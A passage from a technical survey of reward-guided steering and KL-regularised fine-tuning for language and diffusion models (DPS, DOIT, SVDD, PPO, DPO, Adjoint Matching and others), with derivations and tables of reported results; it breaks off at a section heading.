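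When the available model was fine-tuned for a different reward, Chakraborty and colleagues recover that reward from the log-ratio for complete answers. They then reweight the model's endings by the difference between the new reward and the old one. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) applies the same identity to a change of prompt, comparing a model's probabilities with and without a list of desired attributes.

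### Tests against fine-tuned models

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* compared steering with PPO, DPO and a related preference method called IPO, using PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. When the reward was response length, tokenwise steering gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than all three. It improved helpfulness and harmlessness only a little. Choosing among blocks worked much better and beat PPO and IPO, but did not match best-of-K. Weak value estimates may explain part of this. On test data, the value networks picked the answer people preferred from a pair about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

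Steering and fine-tuning also worked together. Blockwise steering with 8 candidates per block on a DPO-trained model gave about the same trade-off as steering with 32 on the original model. The value network was trained without the DPO-trained model.

Han and colleagues steered 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, and asked GPT-4 to compare the results. For summaries, GPT-4 preferred the steered model to the unsteered one 75% of the time, to a PPO-trained model 60% of the time and to best-of-128 49% of the time. In chat, it preferred the steered model to a DPO-trained one 55% of the time. PPO remained unstable on the chat data after more than 20 hyperparameter searches, so these tests are weaker evidence of how steering compares with well-tuned PPO.

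In the same study, steering improved as the value estimates became more accurate. Increasing the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples reduced the value network's validation error from 0.85 to 0.68 and raised the steered model's average reward from 0.29 to 0.41. Han and colleagues also steered GPT-3.5, whose weights they could not change, using the five most likely tokens that OpenAI's interface returned. On a task that required calls to a home-search tool, a 1-billion-parameter value network raised the success rate from 62.8% to 84.5% when the prompt contained an example.

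Chakraborty and colleagues likewise used GPT-4 as a judge. Their method beat or tied DPO-trained models in 70% to 77% of comparisons, and expected-reward steering in 65% to 67%. Counting ties inflates these figures, and the version of expected-reward steering they tested had no trained value network.

The cleanest comparison of expected rewards with soft values comes from Zhou and colleagues, who guided Llama models with 8 billion parameters using a value network with 1 billion:

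| Base model and test | Unsteered accuracy | Expected reward: accuracy | Expected reward: KL | Soft value: accuracy | Soft value: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 6.39 | 78.4% | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 7.43 | 85.1% | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 15.27 | 27.1% | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 26.8 | 46.7% | 8.69 |

The soft value improved accuracy only slightly more, but with between a third and a half of the KL divergence, as the theory predicts for a method with the right target. A 1B-parameter value network also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%.

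In another of their tests, steering succeeded where fine-tuning failed. The task, designed by Bachmann and Nagarajan, is to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. Ordinary training teaches the model a shortcut, which is to pick one of the d branches at random and follow it to the end, so it is right 1/d of the time. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, and RPO, a variant of DPO, never did better than this, and DPO fell to zero. Steering reached almost perfect accuracy. The best fine-tuned model would also solve the task, so the failure lies in the training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a network has trouble unlearning the shortcut. Steering by expected reward worked equally well, because after the first step the base model is certain either to succeed or to fail, and in both cases the expected reward equals the soft value.

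### Steering only some tokens

If the base model is almost sure of the next token, a value estimate rarely changes the choice. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore steer only where the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, exceeds a threshold (*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*). The best threshold was usually about 1, roughly the entropy of a choice between two or three equally likely tokens. Scoring ten candidates with a value network as large as the base model takes about ten extra runs per steered token. Steering only a fifth of the tokens reduces this to an average of about two per token, and in most settings this sparse steering matched best-of-8.

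Nearly all models gave the best results when the method steered between 20% and 80% of the tokens. The scores in the table come from a reward model not used in training, and they cover harmful requests and ordinary instructions. The instruct models are the developers' own fine-tuned versions.

| Model and test | Base | Instruct | Every token steered | Some tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −10.27 | 7.52 | 12.86 | 12.66 |
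| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | 2.55 | 4.20 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 3.67 | 17.92 | 15.95 | 15.45 |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions | 2.39 | 10.06 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | −23.34 | 4.14 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instructions | −12.50 | 11.06 | 1.54 | 1.37 |

Sparse steering clearly improved on full steering only for the Qwen models on ordinary instructions. In the other cases, its advantage was that it needed less computation. The differences were smaller when GPT-4o scored the same kinds of answers from 1 to 10. For Qwen3-1.7B on instructions, the scores were 6.97 for sparse steering, 6.89 for full steering and 6.95 for the instruct model.

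With exact values, leaving out tokens could only move the sampler away from the tilted distribution. In the two-token example, steering only the first token gives BB a probability of 0.375 instead of 0.625. The improvement from leaving out tokens therefore suggests the values were noisy. If a token has a probability of 1% and the network overestimates its V/β by 1, its probability rises to 2.7%. This hardly matters at one position, but over 200 positions it adds about three unwanted tokens.

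The values in this study are also hard to interpret as estimates of h or of expected reward. Hu and colleagues found that the usual squared error made the predictions almost constant after the first few tokens. Their alternative compares only the average prediction over an answer with its reward:

L(θ) = ( (1/T) Σ_t V_θ(s_t) − r(x) )²

This raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B on instructions from 3.13 to 5.53 under full steering. The resulting values also fell more sharply at nonsense words inserted in the middle of an answer. But many different value functions minimise this loss. A network that predicts zero for every prefix except the last, where it predicts T times the reward, has no error but would be useless for steering early tokens. The training answers also came from a mixture of other models. The method has no known target distribution, although it works better in these tests than the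 version with the standard loss.

For Llama, steering closed most of the gap to the instruct model on harmful requests, but a large gap remained on following instructions. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the base model, which often repeated the question or looped on the same phrases. When this happens, the base model's ten most likely tokens may include no good continuation for the value network to choose.

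## Estimating the added drift for a frozen diffusion model

A language model's sampler only has to compare the values of candidate tokens, but a diffusion sampler needs a gradient of log h at the current noisy picture, with one component for every number in the picture. The reward network does not supply this gradient directly, because it is trained on finished pictures and its score for a half-denoised one means little. Every estimator of the added drift σ²∇ log h therefore has to use finished pictures that the noisy one might become.

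### Scoring the predicted clean picture

The cheapest method uses a picture that the denoising network already predicts, the average x̂(x) of all the finished pictures that could follow from x. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Chung and colleagues designed for restoring damaged images, evaluates the reward there and adds the drift

(σ²/β) ∇ₓ r( x̂(x) )

This takes one backward pass through the denoiser and the reward network, so the reward must be differentiable. The method replaces h, the average weight of the possible finished pictures, with the weight of the average picture.

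Suppose that a noisy picture is equally likely to become a red bicycle, with a reward of 2, or a blue one, with a reward of 0, and that β = 1. The average weight is (e² + 1)/2 = 4.19. The average of the two pictures is a purple blend. If the reward rises in proportion to the share of red, the blend has a reward of 1 and a weight of e, or 2.72. A real reward network could give the blend almost any score, because it wasn't trained on such blends.

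DPS also gets the gradient wrong, and the sampler follows the gradient. Let p be the chance that the picture ends up red. The exact log h is log(1 − p + p e²), whose slope in p is 3.9 at p = 0.1 and 0.95 at p = 0.9. DPS uses a slope of 2 everywhere, so it errs in the same way as the expected-reward rule for language models.

In this two-outcome case, with a memoryless sampler and small steps, p behaves under DPS like a Brownian motion in rescaled time until it reaches 0 or 1. Its drift is a constant c, the reward gap divided by β. If the base model draws red with probability p₀, DPS therefore draws it with probability (1 − exp(−2cp₀)) / (1 − exp(−2c)).

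| Red under the base model | Reward gap divided by β | Exact steering | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 45% | 34% |
| 50% | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 90% | 2 | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 99.6% | 18% |

The error is small for a mild reward and severe when a strong reward favours something rare. Potaptchik and colleagues saw the same tendency when they steered a model of handwritten digits toward a mixture of 40% nines, with smaller shares of 1, 3, 5 and 7. DPS produced far too many nines. It also put too many samples in the largest cluster of a two-dimensional test distribution.

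### Averaging over complete runs

To avoid scoring a blend, the sampler can run the base model from x to the end several times and average exp(r/β) over the finished pictures. The gradient is harder to get. One can differentiate the log of the average through every denoising step, but this takes a lot of memory and still requires a differentiable reward.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, avoid these derivatives with a method called DOIT. Only the first step of each run depends directly on x, and its distribution is a Gaussian with a known formula, so they differentiate that formula instead of the reward. If run i takes its first step with noise εᵢ and ends with weight wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β), the estimate for small steps is approximately

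∇ log h ≈ ( 1 / (σ√δ) ) · Σ wᵢ εᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The sampler therefore moves in directions where a random first step led to a high reward. The reward can be any program that returns a number.

The ratio makes the estimate biased. With a single run, the weight cancels and the estimate is pure noise. With M runs and a mild reward, the average push is 1 − 1/M times the correct one, so two runs give half the correct push. The estimate's random error acts like extra noise with roughly 1/M of the sampler's own variance. In *Steepest Guidance*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) measured a large bias in this kind of estimator for a one-dimensional Gaussian with a linear reward. Differentiating through the runs gives no bias in that case, because every run has the same gradient.

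Complete runs are also slow. Zhu and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 toward a higher aesthetic score and compared complete runs with a shortcut:

| Method | Average aesthetic score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.37 | 1.3 |
| DOIT with complete runs | 6.71 | 39.6 |
| DOIT with the shortcut | 6.73 | 1.7 |

The shortcut draws M possible next states and predicts a clean picture from each, reusing the denoiser output the sampler already computed for x, so it needs no extra denoiser calls. However, the predictions differ only by the noise of one step, so the method in effect measures the slope of the reward around a single predicted picture. This brings back the bias of DPS, although the reward no longer has to be differentiable. Both steered versions also multiplied the push by 6, which is not the same as lowering the temperature. The similar scores therefore don't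 show that either version reaches the tilted distribution.

The shortcut worked well for raising rewards. When Zhu and colleagues generated four images and kept the best, steering each one raised the average ImageReward score from 0.70 to 0.88. They also used a learned estimate of future reward to steer diffusion models that choose actions for simulated walking and running robots. Over nine tasks, the average score was 87.6, compared with 86.1 for the best other steering method and 86.6 for the best of four trained baselines.

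### Finished pictures in one network call

Complete runs would take much less compute if a single network call could replace each one. Existing one-step generators can't do this because they map each noisy picture to one fixed result, and the average needs a range of possible results. Potaptchik and colleagues train a network called a Meta Flow Map that takes the noisy picture, its noise level and some fresh noise, and returns a random finished picture from the right distribution. Changing the fresh noise gives another draw. The training happens once and involves no reward. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Their ImageNet version has an FID of 1.97 in four steps, compared with 1.51 for the deterministic model they started from.

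They estimate the gradient of log h from N such draws in two ways. If the reward is differentiable, they average exp(r/β) over the draws, take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to x. If it isn't, they use an identity that follows from Tweedie's formula under the memoryless schedule:

∇ log h = ( m(t)/n(t)² ) · ( reward-weighted average picture − plain average picture )

where m and n are the amounts of picture and noise in the training mixture. For the plain average they use the network's own prediction. Pan and colleagues use a related one-step network and compute both averages from the same draws. Their estimate is exactly zero when all rewards are equal, whereas the other version still contains sampling noise.

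For finite N, both estimates are biased, because they take a ratio of averages or the log of an average. In the differentiable version with N = 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving the gradient of the reward at one random finished picture. On average this is the gradient of the expected reward, so the sampler follows the expected reward at N = 1 and comes close to following the soft value only as N grows.

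In the test with two-dimensional clusters, where the target was known exactly, steering with 128 draws per step cut the distance to the target from 2.49 to 0.29 without reward gradients and to 0.51 with them. A network that Potaptchik and colleagues fine-tuned toward the same optimal drift reached 0.20. On a second measure of distance, steering without gradients came closest, so neither steering nor fine-tuning was clearly better. In higher dimensions, on both the digits and ImageNet, steering with reward gradients did much better than steering without them.

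The largest test steered pictures of tabby cats toward three learned preference scores. Even with N = 1, the average reward exceeded that of the best of 1,000 unsteered pictures, with less than a hundredth of the network evaluations. But the estimated pushes were so large that Potaptchik and colleagues rescaled each one to the length of the base model's drift. This keeps the push's direction but discards its size, which depends on β and the noise strength, so the steered pictures need not follow the tilted distribution.

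### Following the expected reward on purpose

Takakura and colleagues respond to the bias by changing what they estimate. Their steepest guidance adds the drift

(σ²/β) ∇ E_p[ r(X₁) | x ]

The expected reward is a plain average, so a finite number of finished images drawn from the right distribution gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. In practice, Takakura and colleagues draw them with faster approximate samplers, which brings back some bias.

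This drift is the best push at the current moment if no steering follows. The gain in average reward is provably exactly twice β times the KL divergence of the paths, so steering never lowers the penalised score. The drift does not in general produce the tilted distribution, for the same reason that expected-reward steering of text does not. A regularised version can come arbitrarily close to that distribution under certain conditions. It adds noise and a matching multiple of the base model's score, which pull the samples at time t toward the base distribution multiplied by exp(expected reward/β). At t = 1 the expected reward is the reward itself, so this product becomes the tilted distribution.

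One test of this used two clusters centred at −3 and 3, with a reward of 10 for any positive number. Guidance from a finite-sample estimate of log h sometimes left samples in the wrong cluster. Steepest guidance put samples in the right cluster but distorted its shape, while the regularised version came close to the target.

### Training a network to supply h

All these methods repeat their estimates during every generation. An alternative is to train a network to predict h from a noisy picture. Training works as it does for text, with noisy copies of pictures from the base distribution as inputs and exp(r/β) of the clean originals as labels. But the network's slope must also be right, and a small error in its output doesn't guarantee a small error in its slope. *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives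 the example of the function sin(nx)/n. As n grows, its height shrinks to zero, but its slope keeps swinging between −1 and 1.

They therefore add a penalty on the network's gradient:

average of [ ( h_θ(x_t) − exp( r(x₁)/β ) )² + λ |∇h_θ(x_t)|² ]

The penalty suppresses such ripples but also flattens the true slope, so λ must shrink as the training set grows. If λ shrinks too fast, the ripples return. The sampler obtains the drift by differentiating log h_θ, so the reward need not be differentiable.

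In two tests on two-dimensional clusters, one arranged in a grid and one in a ring, they measured how far the samples would have to move on average to match the tilted distribution:

| Method | Grid: distance | Grid: average reward | Ring: distance | Ring: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.42 | −10.46 | 3.44 | −9.12 |
| Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning | 2.89 | −0.21 | 1.90 | −1.28 |
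| DPS | 18.68 | −430.81 | 10.32 | −492.07 |
| DAS, a particle method | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.60 | −1.43 |
| Learned h with gradient penalty | 0.25 | −0.34 | 0.22 | −1.32 |

Fine-tuning earned the highest reward in both tests but ended much further from the target than the learned h. In the grid test, DPS did worse than no steering. Its average reward implies that some samples landed more than 20 units from the centre, although the clusters lie within about 6 units of it. This suggests that the sampler became unstable, in addition to being biased by scoring an average.

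The learned h also restored 40 blurred or partly erased flower photographs better than DPS did. For one type of blur, its restored pictures had a signal-to-noise ratio of 27.4 decibels, compared with 25.5 for DPS.

DEFT, which Denker and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a network to output the gradient of log h directly, which avoids differentiating an estimate of h. Chang and colleagues point out that DEFT requires samples from the tilted distribution. These are easy to get for deblurring, because a sharp photograph and its blurred copy form a suitable training pair. For a general reward, producing such samples is the original problem. Denker and colleagues later proposed retraining repeatedly to get around this.

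### Choosing among candidate next states

SVDD (Li et al., 2024) needs no gradients. At each step, the base model draws M candidate next states, and the sampler picks one with probability proportional to exp(V/β), where V is the candidate's estimated value. This estimate can come from a trained network or from the reward for the candidate's predicted clean image, and errors in either affect which candidate is picked.

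A finite M adds error even when the values are exact. In the earlier example of Brownian motion with reward 2x, exact steering moves the average end point from 0 to 2, but SVDD with 100 steps and M = 4 candidates per step moves it only to about 1.5. The shift is multiplied by 1 − 1/M, as in DOIT, because DOIT averages the random steps with the same weights that SVDD uses to choose one of them.

According to Zhu and colleagues, many search methods just keep the best candidate. In this example, that moves the average end point to about 10, or about 15 with 200 steps, and changing β makes no difference. The best of four random steps is about one standard deviation above the mean however weak the reward is, and these gains add up faster than the exact push does. Keeping the best candidate therefore searches for high rewards without targeting a tilted distribution.

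Takakura and colleagues compared three methods on 32 images of a golden-yellow lion, using the ImageReward score:

| Image model | Unsteered | Steepest guidance | DOIT | SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | −0.39 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.05 | 1.66 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

Steepest guidance also came first for PickScore, blueness and how well the image file compresses. The push strength of steepest guidance and DOIT was tuned separately for each model and reward.

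### Rare rewards and the convergence guarantees

As with text, sampled estimates of h are unreliable when high rewards are rare. Suppose the weight is 1 with probability h and 0 otherwise. The average over M runs then has a relative standard error of √((1 − h)/(hM)). Reducing this error to 10% takes 100 runs when h = 0.5 and 9,900 when h = 0.01. The gradient is even harder to estimate, because it depends entirely on the few successful runs. If one run in 100 succeeds, DOIT pushes the picture in the direction of that run's first random step, and if none succeeds, it doesn't push the picture at all.

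The guarantee that Zhu and colleagues prove shows the same dependence. They treat the target as the base distribution conditioned on an event, such as a reward above some threshold. For the exponential tilt, the event is that the rejection sampler described earlier would accept the finished picture. They assume that this event has probability at least ρ and that the denoising network's output changes smoothly with its input. With high probability, the total variation distance between DOIT's output and real data conditioned on the event is then at most, up to constants, the sum of

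- the base model's own distance from the real data, divided by ρ
- an error from using M runs per step, which shrinks like M^(−1/12) apart from logarithms
- an error from the finite step size.

If the base model is within 0.001 of the real data and ρ = 0.01, the first part is 0.1. Halving the second part takes about 4,000 times as many runs. To keep the estimate stable, the theorem also raises any estimated h below M^(−1/6) to that value. With a million runs this floor is 0.1, so a state with h = 0.01 gets about a tenth of the correct push. The theorem covers complete runs, but most of the experiments used the shortcut.

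For Meta Flow Maps, Potaptchik and colleagues bound the KL divergence from the tilted distribution by C(1/K + 1/N), where K is the number of steps and N the number of draws per step. They assume a perfectly trained map, a bounded reward with a bounded gradient, an optimal drift that changes smoothly, and a noise strength that stays between two positive limits. The memoryless schedule breaks the last condition at both ends of the run, so strictly the bound covers only a run that leaves out those ends. The rate looks much better than DOIT's, but C grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

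Chang and colleagues assume that the target distribution has bounded support and that the final weight stays between two positive numbers, which excludes hard constraints. With n training images in d dimensions, the squared error of their estimated guidance falls as n^(−2/(d+8)), again ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this error takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and about 10^119 times as much for 28-by-28-pixel images. If the images lie in a lower-dimensional linear subspace, the subspace's dimension replaces d in the rate. The error bound grows without limit near the end of generation, so the analysis assumes that the sampler stops slightly early.

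The guarantee for regularised steepest guidance requires a strong push and a log-Sobolev inequality, which roughly means that random local moves can explore the whole distribution quickly. Distributions with widely separated clusters satisfy this inequality only with a very poor constant, which makes the bound weak.

### Masked and other discrete diffusion models

When a diffusion model generates text or protein sequences, the state is a string of symbols, so the gradient of log h does not exist. A masked diffusion model starts with every position hidden and reveals a few at each step. The exact correction is again the ratio rule, which requires a value for every possible reveal. A protein with 100 hidden positions and 20 possible amino acids at each has 2,000 possible single reveals. If the value network also accepts blends of symbols as input, one gradient can approximate all 2,000 values.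 The approximation may be inaccurate, because a gradient describes small changes and replacing a mask with an amino acid is a large change.

Revealing several positions at once causes another error. The base model draws them independently, but the reward may depend on the combination. In the earlier two-token example, each position is B with probability 0.75 under the tilted distribution. A sampler that steers the two positions separately and reveals them together produces BB with probability 0.56 instead of 0.625, and AA with probability 0.06 instead of 0.125. Revealing one position at a time avoids this error but takes more steps.

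The estimators also change when the samples are strings. The average of several strings is not a string, so DPS has no predicted clean sample to score. Filling all the hidden positions in one network call gives a complete string, but it ignores how the positions depend on each other. If the base model produces only AA and BB, with equal probability, then on average half of the strings filled this way will be AB or BA, and the estimate of h will include their rewards. SVDD needs the fewest changes because it only draws candidate strings and compares their values.

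## Putting the same control into the weights

Most of the estimators described so far repeat their computation for every output. Fine-tuning does the computation once, during training, and stores the same correction in the network's weights. Training methods differ in where they get the signal for this correction, and some would not produce the tilted distribution even with perfect training.

### Policy gradients with a KL penalty

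The most direct method lets the current model q write an answer x and computes the penalised reward

R(x) = r(x) − β log( q(x)/p(x) )

It then makes x more likely if R(x) exceeds some baseline c, and less likely otherwise. Averaged over answers, this follows the gradient of the penalised objective with respect to the weights:

∇J(q) = E_q[ ( R(x) − c ) ∇ log q(x) ]

The choice of c does not change the average update, but a good choice reduces its random variation. When q reaches the tilted distribution, the penalised reward R(x) equals β log Z for every answer. In the three-answer example at β = 1, it is 0 − log(0.353/0.7) = 0.68 for the curt answer and 2 − log(0.373/0.1) = 0.68 for the excellent one. With c = 0.68, no sampled answer then changes the model.

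PPO trains a value network, or critic, alongside the model to give each token its own signal. The critic estimates the penalised reward that the current model will still receive from a partial answer. The soft value V is the same quantity for the best model, so the two agree only once training has succeeded. GRPO has no critic, so it uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline and gives every token of an answer the same signal. It divides that signal by the standard deviation of those rewards. If the KL penalty is a separate term, the effective temperature for each prompt becomes β times that standard deviation. For a right-or-wrong reward, this is 0.5β if the tuned model solves the problem half the time, and 0.14β if it solves it 2% of the time.

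### Reading values from log-ratios

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, build the link between log-ratios and soft values into the network. Their method, KLQ, defines the value of adding token a to the partial answer s as

Q(s, a) = β log( q(a | s)/p(a | s) ) + V_θ(s)

where V_θ is a small extra output of the language model. Training fits Q with a squared error, and this changes q as well, so the method needs no separate rule for updating the model. The fit uses the errors

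δ_t = V_θ(s_{t+1}) − V_θ(s_t) − β log( q(a_t | s_t)/p(a_t | s_t) )

with r(x) in place of V_θ(s_{t+1}) at the last token. If every error is zero, adding them up along an answer gives β log(q(x)/p(x)) = r(x) − V_θ(s₀), which is the tilted distribution.

Brown and colleagues prove that minimising this loss exactly in every round produces the same models as a modified PPO that penalises each round for moving away from the previous one. That penalty has strength β(1 − α)/α, where α is a step size between 0 and 1. All their experiments used α = 1, which makes this penalty zero. They trained a model with one billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to answer users, and KLQ reached about the same reward as PPO. GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's answers at every value of β they tried, but the uncertainty is large because they used only 32 prompts per task.

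Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, drop the extra output too. Their value loss for an answer is

½ [ Σ_t ( β log( q(a_t | s_t)/p(a_t | s_t) ) − β KL(s_t) ) − ( r(x) − r̄ ) ]²

where KL(s_t) is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at s_t, and r̄ is the average reward of several answers to the prompt. A model with zero loss on every answer satisfies

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp( r(x)/β + Σ_t KL(s_t) )

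This differs from the tilted distribution because it gives extra probability to answers that pass through states where the model has changed most. The difference arises because Kang, Feng and colleagues use the tuned model's ordinary expected reward as the value, which leaves out the KL penalties still to come. In the two-token example at β = 1, the first token is B with probability 0.79 instead of 0.75, and BA is 27% more likely than AA, although the two should be equally likely.

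The full method adds a PPO-style update whose signal is each token's log-ratio minus KL(s_t). Before normalisation and clipping, this update increases the divergence from the base model, so it pushes the model further in the direction it has already moved. In the paper's ablation, it made learning much faster and the divergence much larger. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, VIMPO reached an average accuracy of 39.5% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 37.4% for GRPO. With a quarter of the training rewards flipped, VIMPO reached 35.9% after 200 steps and GRPO reached 32.2%. Each method had one run, with β = 0.0005 for VIMPO and no KL penalty for GRPO. These results measure accuracy and provide little evidence about the distance from a tilted distribution.

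Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a value network nor a reward model. Rearranging the formula for the tilted distribution gives

r(x) = β log( p⋆(x)/p(x) ) + β log Z

Suppose people prefer answer x to answer y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The unknown log Z cancels in the difference, so a training program can fit the log-ratios to recorded choices directly, with the loss

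−log σ( β log( q(x)/p(x) ) − β log( q(y)/p(y) ) )

for each pair in which people chose x. In the three-answer example, the log-ratios of the tilted model are 1.32 for the excellent answer and −0.68 for the curt one, and they differ by 2, the gap in reward. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, DPO reaches the tilted distribution for whatever reward explains the choices. With a finite set of pairs, it has no direct evidence about answers that appear in none of them. Brown and colleagues cite a follow-up by DPO's inventors that interprets the method as learning values token by token.

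| Method | Where the value is | Result of perfect training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | Separate critic | Tilted distribution |
| GRPO with KL penalty | None, only a group average | Tilted distribution, with a temperature that varies by prompt |
| KLQ | Extra output plus log-ratio | Tilted distribution |
| VIMPO, value loss alone | Log-ratio | Tilted distribution distorted by the KL terms |
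| DPO | Log-ratio | Tilted distribution for the fitted reward |

### Adjoint Matching, step by step

For images, a differentiable reward provides more information than a score, because its gradient gives the direction in which each finished picture should change. Adjoint Matching, which Domingo-Enrich and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this gradient and still aims at the tilted distribution. Each round of training has three steps:

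1. The current model generates a batch of pictures under the memoryless noise schedule, and the program stores every noisy picture X_t along the way.
2. At each finished picture, the program computes g(1) = ∇r(X₁)/β. It then carries this vector back along the stored path with g(t − δ) = g(t) + δ (∇b)ᵀ g(t), where ∇b is the matrix of derivatives of the base model's drift at X_t.
3. A regression adjusts the weights so that the push u, the difference between the tuned and base drifts, comes closer to σ² g(t) at every stored picture. The loss is the sum of |u − σ² g|²/σ².

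The vector g(t) gives the change in the final reward, divided by β, if someone moved the noisy picture slightly at time t and the base drift carried that change to the end. It differs from path to path, and the regression learns its average at each noisy picture. At the optimum this average is exactly what steering needs. The gradient of h(x, t) is the average of exp(r/β) g(t) over the base model's paths from x. Steering reweights those paths by exp(r/β)/h, so dividing by h gives

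∇ log h(x, t) = E_steered[ g(t) | X_t = x ]

The second step differentiates only the frozen base model. The full gradient of the penalised objective also contains derivatives of the push. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove these terms because they average to zero at the optimum. Each update then takes less computation and can have less random error, but away from the optimum it no longer follows the gradient of the objective.

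For Brownian motion with the reward a·x, the base drift is zero, so g(t) = a on every path and a single regression gives the exact push. With the reward −x²/2, g(t) depends on where the path ends, which depends on the current push. If each round fits its targets perfectly, the pull toward zero near the start of the path has strength 1, 0.37, 0.53 and 0.49 in the first four rounds. The correct strength is 0.5.

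Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal push is the only critical point of the expected loss, so training cannot settle at a wrong push where the gradient is zero. The theorem assumes the push can be any function of the noisy picture and the time. A real network may still stall, because there may be no small change to its weights that moves the push in the required direction. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence.

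They fine-tuned a flow-matching model on 40,000 prompts. The reward was the ImageReward score multiplied by λ, which is equivalent to using the unscaled score with β = 1/λ. The table gives results for noiseless sampling on new prompts. ClipScore measures agreement with the caption, HPSv2 is a preference model that training did not use, and diversity is the average difference between pictures for the same prompt. DRaFT-1 sends the reward gradient through only the last denoising step and has no KL penalty.

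| Method | λ | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT-1 | – | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Full gradient, discrete version | 12,500 | 29.3 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Full gradient, continuous version | 12,500 | 29.5 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint Matching | 1,000 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching | 12,500 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At λ = 12,500, Adjoint Matching matched DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 and kept much more diversity. Adjoint Matching and the two full-gradient methods have the same optimum at that λ, and all the methods trained for roughly the same time. The large differences between these three therefore reflect how close each came to that optimum, and at least two were still far from it.

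Guo and colleagues control the noiseless flow and so give up the exact tilted distribution. Because the backward pass takes a lot of computation for large models, they carry the gradient back through only the last few denoising steps. On FLUX.2-Klein this cut the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds. In their simple Gaussian examples the optimal control is strongest late in generation, which supports the shortcut for rewards that depend on details formed late. A reward for overall composition might need earlier corrections.

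### Weighted samples and approximate values

Adjoint Matching needs a differentiable reward. In *Diffusion Controller*, Yang and colleagues derive two methods that do not. One is a policy gradient with a KL penalty at each denoising step, including a PPO version. The other is ordinary diffusion training on the base model's own pictures, with each picture's loss ℓ(x) multiplied by exp(r(x)/β). The second method works because

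E_p[ exp( r(x)/β ) ℓ(x) ] = Z · E_p⋆[ ℓ(x) ]

so the weighted loss has the same minimum as training on pictures from the tilted distribution, which nobody has. The network learns to denoise finished pictures with the right frequencies, so the starting-noise bias does not arise either. The disadvantage is that a few heavily weighted pictures dominate the loss when β is small.

The experiments departed from this theorem in two ways. First, the weights were (1 + r − b)^2000, where b is an average reward, so a reward 0.001 above b multiplied a picture's weight by 7.4. Second, Yang and colleagues drew new pictures from the current model every two updates, so each later round of weighting tilted an already tilted model. If every round used the exponential weights and reached the minimum of its loss, n rounds would give the tilted distribution at temperature β/n, and the result would depend on the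 number of rounds as much as on β.

In their architecture, as in the steered model, the base network stays frozen, and a side network with 12 million parameters takes its output at each step and adds a correction. This works even when the base model's owner shares only those outputs. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, they compared it with LoRA, which trains small additions to the base model's own weight matrices. With weighted samples, HPSv2 scored the side network's pictures higher than the base model's 68% of the time, compared with 61% for LoRA. With PPO, LoRA reached 90% and the side network 70%, while training both together reached 94%.

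Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, store an approximate value in the weights. Their program takes a noisy picture from a buffer of earlier runs, lets the tuned model denoise it by one step, predicts the clean picture and scores it. The reward gradient then flows back through that single step. For a picture with t denoising steps left, the loss is

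−γ^(t−1) r( x̂(x_next) ) + β KL( tuned step ‖ base step )

where x̂ is the predicted clean picture and γ ≤ 1 is a discount factor. Perfect training would make each step proportional to the base step times exp(γ^(t−1) r(x̂)/β). With γ = 1 and small steps, this is the correction that DPS computes during sampling, so the bias from scoring one predicted picture moves into the weights.

The discount reduces the influence of the early predictions, which are the least reliable. For γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the first step receives 0.6% of the reward signal. A consistency model, a network that maps a noisy picture directly to the end of its noiseless path, replaces the blurred average with a sharp picture. But it still gives one ending, while the soft value requires an average over many. In tests with Stable Diffusion v1.5, the method raised the aesthetic score with less loss of diversity and caption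 agreement than DRaFT and ReFL, another method that uses reward gradients. This is good evidence that the method reduces over-optimisation, but its optimum is not the tilted distribution.

### A convergence rate

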